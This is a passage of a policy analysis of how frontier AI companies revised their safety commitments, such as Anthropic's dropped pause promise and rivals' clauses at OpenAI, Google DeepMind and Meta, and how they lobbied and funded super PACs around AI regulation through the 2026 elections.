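- The evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either.
- The political climate was "anti-regulatory," and the federal government had made little progress on safety.
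- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Only the second reason is directly about regulation, but the other two also depend on governments. Ambiguous evidence is a problem partly because it won't persuade officials to act, and companies may need government help to achieve the strongest security.

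In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, denies that the poor prospects for regulation prompted the change. He says those prospects were already well known by then, and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

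Government inaction didn't trigger the new policy, but Karnofsky's case against a pause assumes that governments won't impose one on everybody. He writes that the situation might be different if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power.

His colleagues were more direct. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who later backed Coxon's warning, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies had always depended on becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen." Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, as saying the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Futurism.

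### When would Anthropic still wait?

An appendix to the new policy covers three situations involving competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as long as it needs to show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
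- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their safety and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a serious effort to match it, but it may not delay.

Anthropic's old and new policies both amount to matching its rivals in the two-firm game, but from different starting points. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

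The starting point matters because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Under the old policy it was supposed to pause when in doubt, but under the new one it can continue. One careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment.

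The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because others already pose similar risks, it must publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with theirs and explaining what it has done to encourage regulation. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but has not restored the promise to pause. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and described this as mostly a clarification. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a highly capable model more precisely. Anthropic's models qualify if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive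 cost, or if automated research is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress.

### What the other companies say about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on rivals to its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the company can make the adjustment only if this doesn't raise the overall level of risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

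In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It added that whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the rule might not apply if a rival's model already offered the same dangerous ability.

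| Company | When rivals matter | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Rivals contain the risk, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it has contained the risk too |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements if overall risk doesn't rise |
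| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Decline to follow some of its own |
| Meta (2025) | A rival's model already makes the same harm possible | Treat its own model as less critical |

A company might write clauses like these because it wants to match its rivals or because it wants a way out of a burdensome promise. The wording doesn't show which, though OpenAI's clause would be harder to abuse than Google DeepMind's because OpenAI has to announce that it is using the clause.

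### Does one company's restraint achieve so little?

The claim that one company can hardly reduce the risk is probably too strong. In Gan's model of three companies, one that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would. But that result depends on the other two slowing down too once the pressure on them eases.

Karnofsky expects the opposite. He writes that some unnamed companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning," so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm example, such a company would have an L below 290 and race whatever the other firm did. Earning its trust wouldn't change that, and only a government could restrain it.

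A pause could also reduce the risk indirectly, by changing what governments do. Williams and Freund argue that a company that paused would credibly signal that the danger is serious, which might push others to act. A company that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway would have much less effect.

Karnofsky thinks an early pause would backfire. He writes that if Anthropic had paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist," and its rivals would have found it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw. That is plausible, but it gives a company a reason to stay ahead until there is an agreement, and the leader also has the most to lose by stopping. He accepts that a pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he says he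 has described in a private document.

No frontier company has tested either view with a long pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. OpenAI later said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the website ai-today.org. The pause was too short to show whether rivals would have followed or pulled ahead, but it does show that a company can stop for a while without a law and without waiting for its competitors.

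### Could a rule reach everyone?

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript of a January 2026 discussion in Davos, Amodei said he wished AI would take five to ten years to surpass people at everything, as Hassabis expected, but thought one or two more likely. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that they couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

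He then said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would become a contest between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out." This left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, as well as the antitrust problem. Still, he made a fairly specific claim about what he would do if one policy changed, which is more than most leaders have offered.

Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, but it would take coordination. When Minton Beddoes suggested everyone should hope for slower progress, he agreed it would be better for the world. She told the speakers they could do something about that, and the session ended.

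In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the two CEOs sound helpless. The article points out that the other big story at Davos that year was the collapse of the international order, and that this order was the one thing that might have let them slow down.

Hassabis had doubted the value of a pause before. He refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt, and later said that the whole world, including China, would have to take part in a pause and someone would have to monitor it. He also worried that chips would keep improving during a long pause, so when it ended, even an amateur might have enough computing power to build something dangerous. A rule that also limited chips would address this objection, though it would be harder to negotiate.

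So a binding rule would reduce the risk only if it limited training or the use of models inside companies, rather than just requiring disclosure. It would also have to apply in China eventually. A law that bound only American companies would still cover all the companies in this comparison, and they could slow down at least as far as their lead over Chinese developers allowed.

### Is it too late for a rule?

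A law that took three years to pass would come too late if Amodei's forecast of one or two years is right, but early enough if Hassabis's longer forecast is. Both men's companies kept building at full speed, so the fear that rules will come too late probably explains less of Google DeepMind's decision to keep building than of Anthropic's.

The prospects for a rule have also changed. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise, a rule had almost no support in Washington. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July, officials privately admitted that leaving AI alone was untenable. Fears about cyberattacks had already forced them to improvise twice that summer, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios also found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis now roughly agreed on the need for independent testing before release and a body that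 could restrict access to models it considered too dangerous.

Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that Hassabis wanted companies to share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they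 didn't want a pause. Still, they would have had little reason to sign if they were sure that governments would never act.

OpenAI has since taken a similar position. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing through both collective action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another. OpenAI promised specific proposals soon.

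Trump rejected these requests in September, and Democrats can't easily pass a law over his veto even after winning Congress. A rule that slowed training within two years still looks less likely than not. That would put *q* below 51% and make racing the better choice for a firm with an L of 400. But the odds of such a rule have improved since Anthropic changed its policy, and a company that took its own argument seriously would have to keep checking them.

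### What do leaders say in private?

At a conference in New Delhi, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that pretty much all the leading AI chief executives have admitted to an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they will say, "I wish I could stop." He said one of them told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*).

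If the account is accurate, at least one chief executive thought governments would not regulate AI until there were thousands of victims. But the executive is unnamed, so readers cannot ask him what he meant. He may have been exaggerating, as people do in private, and Russell may not have remembered the executive's exact words. Russell also campaigns for regulation, and the story supports his case.

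David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, gave similar evidence to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. He described the chief executives as desperate, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said they see that they are a few years from building something that scares them and want something to "step in and defuse the race," but generally don't believe this is possible. Krueger thinks they are wrong, because governments could slow the race by controlling the supply of computer chips.

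Krueger didn't attribute this view to any particular conversation, so it is best read as an informed observer's interpretation. Besides despair about governments, he mentioned other motives: the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway, the desire to make "tons of money," and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity.

Russell's and Krueger's accounts are believable mainly because they agree with what leaders have said in public. Amodei said at Davos that he wanted more time but couldn't slow down while adversaries abroad kept building, and Anthropic gave a similar reason in its policy for not pausing alone. The two accounts add the possibility that other chief executives feel the same way. They can't show how many do, or that despair about regulation is what keeps those executives building, since an executive could be pessimistic about governments and still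 be building for the money.

### The expectation can make itself come true

The main objection to this argument is that companies influence whether governments regulate them. If they fight regulation and then cite its absence as a reason to race, they are partly responsible for that absence.

In the two-firm example, suppose a law is 60% likely if the firms stay out of politics, but only 40% likely if they oppose it. A firm with an L of 400 would pace at 60% and race at 40%. Opposing the law would therefore make racing its best choice and lower its expected payoff from about −4 to about −17.

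Neither firm in that example has a good reason to fight a law that binds both, because both do better when both pace, whatever the value of L. A company that fights such a law must therefore see its position differently. It may expect to win the race, think the law would miss its real competitors, or believe the danger is small. In each case, it can't honestly say that it races only because governments won't act.

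A company can also lower the odds of government action by announcing that it has given up on a rule. Mowshowitz argues that by accepting the logic of the race, Anthropic made other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and encouraged those that wanted to press ahead anyway. Karnofsky replies that regulators might dismiss the companies' safety recommendations as empty talk, or might conclude that "we can't leave this up to the companies," which he believes is true.

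Other critics think Anthropic should do much more to act on that conclusion. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that companies don't simply have to accept the political will that exists, and that Amodei could help create more by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts so far seem to fall short of what its own logic requires. A defender of the company answered that its published risk reports, outside reviews and industry-wide recommendations are meant to make such laws easier to write.

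The objection applies much more to some companies than to others. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it, while OpenAI and Meta had opposed a stronger California bill the year before. A company that has consistently supported binding rules can fairly cite their absence as a reason for racing, but this is a poor excuse for a company that has worked to block them, even though it may be right that no rule is coming.

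### Did the race slow when rules looked likely?

If pessimism about governments were the main reason for racing, companies should have shown more restraint when regulation looked more likely. Karnofsky recalls that the first safety frameworks appeared in 2023, when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak. Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety, and Biden was about to issue his executive order on AI.

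Anthropic's promises fit the theory well. It made its strongest commitment when hopes for regulation were highest, and withdrew it after those hopes had faded. The pace of development fits the theory much less well. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, Google rushed out Bard to compete with ChatGPT, and Musk publicly launched xAI a few months after calling for a pause.

The companies may have thought even then that a strict law was less than 50% likely, so this doesn't refute the theory. But low expectations of government seem to better explain what companies are willing to promise than how fast they build.

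## What have the companies lobbied for and against?

A company can fairly blame governments for the lack of binding rules only if it hasn't worked to prevent them. The companies' records on this differ widely. Anthropic has supported most of the main American bills on frontier AI, though it first asked California to weaken one of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, then backed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Musk supported the California bill but has taken no prominent position on later ones.

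### How companies influence governments

Companies try to influence the US government in four main ways:

- They pay registered lobbyists to meet lawmakers and officials. Lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they discussed, but not which side they took.
- Companies or their executives give to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs must name their donors.
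- They fund nonprofits known as 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code. These can campaign on issues, and to a limited extent in elections, without naming their donors.
- Executives talk to officials directly, donate to their causes or join advisory bodies.

Direct access is the hardest of these to measure. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the members of a White House advisory council on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. David Sacks reportedly talked Trump out of the stricter draft order in May 2026, and that conversation probably didn't appear in any lobbying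 report.

### How much do they spend on lobbying?

Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, adds up the companies' federal reports. The 2025 figures below come from its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2026 figures combine Issue One's second-quarter count with a first-quarter list that Tech Oversight, another advocacy group, published from Issue One's data.

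| Company | 2025 ($ million) | January to June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | less than 3.6 | 3.6 |
| X (part of Musk's AI business since 2025) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which gives the upper limit for 2025. The figure for X excludes SpaceX's own lobbying, much of which concerns rockets and satellites.

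Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, so POGO's total doesn't belong in the table.

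The totals for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft cover lobbying on much more than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, privacy, online safety and copyright among the subjects they lobby on. Companies don't have to divide their spending by subject, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $26.3 million went to AI.

The best available estimate for AI alone, from Bloomberg Government, is that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 for work that included AI. They received $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, up 38% from a year earlier. The estimate leaves out the companies' own lobbyists, which makes it too low. But it also counts the full fee when a firm lobbied on AI and other issues together, and its search terms included robotics and self-driving cars, which makes it too high. The total includes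 spending by the AI companies' opponents, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

Even OpenAI and Anthropic lobby on many subjects besides safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, lists cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement among these subjects. Anthropic also lobbied on safety standards and export controls, which would keep advanced chips from its Chinese rivals.

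These sums are tiny for the companies. Meta's lobbying budget for 2025 was the largest of any company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Meta takes in that much money about every 70 minutes. A company spending so little can think lobbying is worth trying without being confident that it works.

### Where did each company stand?

The companies' letters and public statements are more informative than their lobbying budgets. A dash in this table means a company took no prominent public position.

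| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Musk or xAI | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021–2024 | — | Regulate risky uses, not all general-purpose models | Put most duties on firms that deploy models | Lighter rules for open models | — | Became law, with duties for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | Governor vetoed it |
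| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | Supported | Supported | Supported | — | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept federal or EU compliance instead | — | Called the signed law a positive step | — | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | — | — | — | Became law in a weaker form |

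### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The proposal would have regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. In 2022, lawmakers began to consider whether a general-purpose model should count as "high-risk" in itself, because people could use it for almost anything.

OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME published the next year. The company wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft likewise wanted most of the duties to fall on businesses that use a model for risky purposes. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then said days later that it had no plans to leave.

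The companies avoided the high-risk label, but the European Parliament wrote separate duties for general-purpose models. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied for lighter regulation. The final compromise kept the duties binding and reserved the strictest for the most powerful models.

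OpenAI got the classification it wanted, but the final law regulated its models more directly than the first draft had. OpenAI's paper probably helped secure the classification, though several governments also wanted it for their own reasons.

In 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers could sign to show that they were complying with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

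### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the strictest frontier AI bill that any American legislature had passed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply.

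Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly wanted the state to hold companies responsible for disasters they caused, instead of enforcing detailed safety rules before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew enough to write such rules well. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

Wiener accepted many of these requests in August. He removed the agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and mostly limited fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

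The change Anthropic wanted most weakened the bill's protection against extinction, because it left more of the enforcement to lawsuits after a disaster, and no one would survive an extinction to sue. Anthropic had a reasonable worry about bad rules, and the amended bill still required audits and a way to shut models down, but the company's influence on the text reduced enforcement.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Google also opposed the bill. Meta objected mainly that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because developers might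 be held responsible for what other people did with them.

Musk broke with the others. He called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill.

The state senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and the legislature approved the final version in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

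### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure and left out the liability rules that had divided the industry. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, before the final vote. OpenAI didn't formally oppose it, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom in August proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government.

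Lawmakers didn't adopt Lehane's proposal as a whole, but the law lets state officials accept an equivalent federal rule on reporting safety incidents. Shortly before the final vote, lawmakers also removed a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had often called too burdensome. Newsom signed the bill that month.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the senate and 119 to 22 in the assembly. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, sponsored it in the assembly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to SB 53 before signing it in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

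### The attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption is when a US federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The most ambitious attempt to preempt state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state rules the moratorium would have blocked.

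OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a federal transparency law instead.

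On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors, attorneys general of both parties, and online child safety groups had objected to it.

Supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, so Issue One overstates the order by calling it a moratorium.

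The three-year freeze that two House members proposed in June 2026 also failed. In July, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise still told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do," but Republicans will lose control of the House in January.

### Is one national standard a good idea?

The industry has a serious case against leaving AI rules to the states. Companies offer the same AI model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere didn't elect its lawmakers. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Large companies can afford lawyers in fifty states, but a start-up often can't, so conflicting rules could protect the companies they are meant to restrain. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified testing that states lack, and only it can negotiate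 with China.

This case is much stronger for rules on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring or chatbots, than for rules on catastrophic risk. Only California and New York have major laws specifically on frontier safety, and the two are so similar that a large company can write one safety framework and send it to both states.

What Congress puts in place of state laws matters more than whether it overrides them. A federal law could set either a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum. Preemption without any federal duties would only remove the binding rules that exist. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said members of both parties reject "preempting with nothing." Brad Carson, who runs the main group opposing the industry's approach, told CNBC he could accept preemption if Congress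 passed a comprehensive law. Both sides could therefore accept a single standard if they agreed on how strict to make it.

### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

A month after the moratorium failed, its supporters began preparing for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. It wants a single national framework with light regulation. It funds ads supporting and opposing candidates through two committees, one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

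Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists the main donors:

- Marc Andreessen gave $25 million.
- Ben Horowitz, his partner at Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million.
- Greg and Anna Brockman together gave at least $25 million.

The Brockmans gave their own money, so the network isn't an arm of OpenAI, but Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in the company. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while White's tracker shows $80.8 million in disclosed contributions. Part of the gap may be money for its nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the nonprofit would spend at least $10 million on ads for federal rather than state regulation.

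The network shares a strategist with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and copied its strategy. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics, and Congress later passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency.

Meta set up its own political committees and focused them mostly on state elections, because state legislators might write AI laws. Totals for congressional races therefore exclude most of the committees' spending. In August 2025 Meta announced a super PAC for California, and a month later the American Technology Excellence Project for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million, starting in Texas and Illinois, and had added one committee for Republicans and one for Democrats.

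### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First, the rival network, supports stricter safeguards and defends state laws. Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs its nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson told CNBC that some of the money came from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

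Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It had restricted the first gift to educating the public about AI policy, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that spring. Many news outlets had wrongly reported that the gift would pay for election ads. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

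When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said that Public First Action may not spend either donation on helping or hurting candidates in federal, state or local elections. It said it wanted the government to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which it believes would help national security and which would also help its business.

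The restriction has less effect than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep election work below half its total spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections, though tax officials might set a stricter limit. Without Anthropic's gifts, it would have to spend some of the other donors' money on education to stay under the limit.

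An ad that educates the public can also help a politician. Transformer describes one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him, without telling anyone how to vote. Transformer also argues that the mistaken reports helped Public First, because politicians thought it had more money for elections than it did. Neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected those reports for weeks.

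Amodei's personal money had no such restriction. He gave $1 million to the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

### The $21.3 million primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary can expect to win the seat. Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025 because of the RAISE Act.

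Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, even though its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the network supported the law as Hochul signed it. CNBC attributes the spending largely to Bores's push for the stronger version. Some of the ads instead attacked him over his earlier job at the software company Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors.

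Public First defended Bores and outspent his opponents. Sledge puts the total for both networks at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million for Public First, which doesn't quite fit that total. On either figure, this primary accounted for about 40% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

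Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won the primary in June 2026, and Bores came second. It's hard to say how much Leading the Future's money contributed to Bores's defeat, because Lasher was a strong candidate with the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Bores also had more AI money supporting him than opposing him, so the result is poor evidence that the better-funded candidate wins.

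Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that all the money had made AI a bigger political issue. The networks' behavior afterward suggests that he was at least partly right, though a losing candidate might be expected to say that.

### What happened in November?

After the New York primary, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly on safe seats, and still had $34 million in cash. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) also describes a watchdog's complaint alleging that the network broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new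 Delaware corporations.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races over the whole election cycle, according to White's tracker, and crypto super PACs spent about $170 million. News reports often combined the two, which makes AI's losses look much larger than they were. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race.

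Readers can use her race-by-race list to separate out the AI money. Some of that money paid for ads in the primaries, and others also spent heavily in the races.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
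| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), partly from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
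| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation. A crypto billionaire funded You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation. About $7.6 million of AI money was on the losing side of these races and $2.5 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money went to South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews won after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline." Stan's figure and White's tracker put the spending there at $4.8 million and $5.2 million, somewhat higher than the amount included in this total.

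The losses are weak evidence of what voters think of Leading the Future's policies, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and most of the AI money in these races backed Republicans. Public First also backed a losing Republican in Alabama. But voters were angry about data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports.

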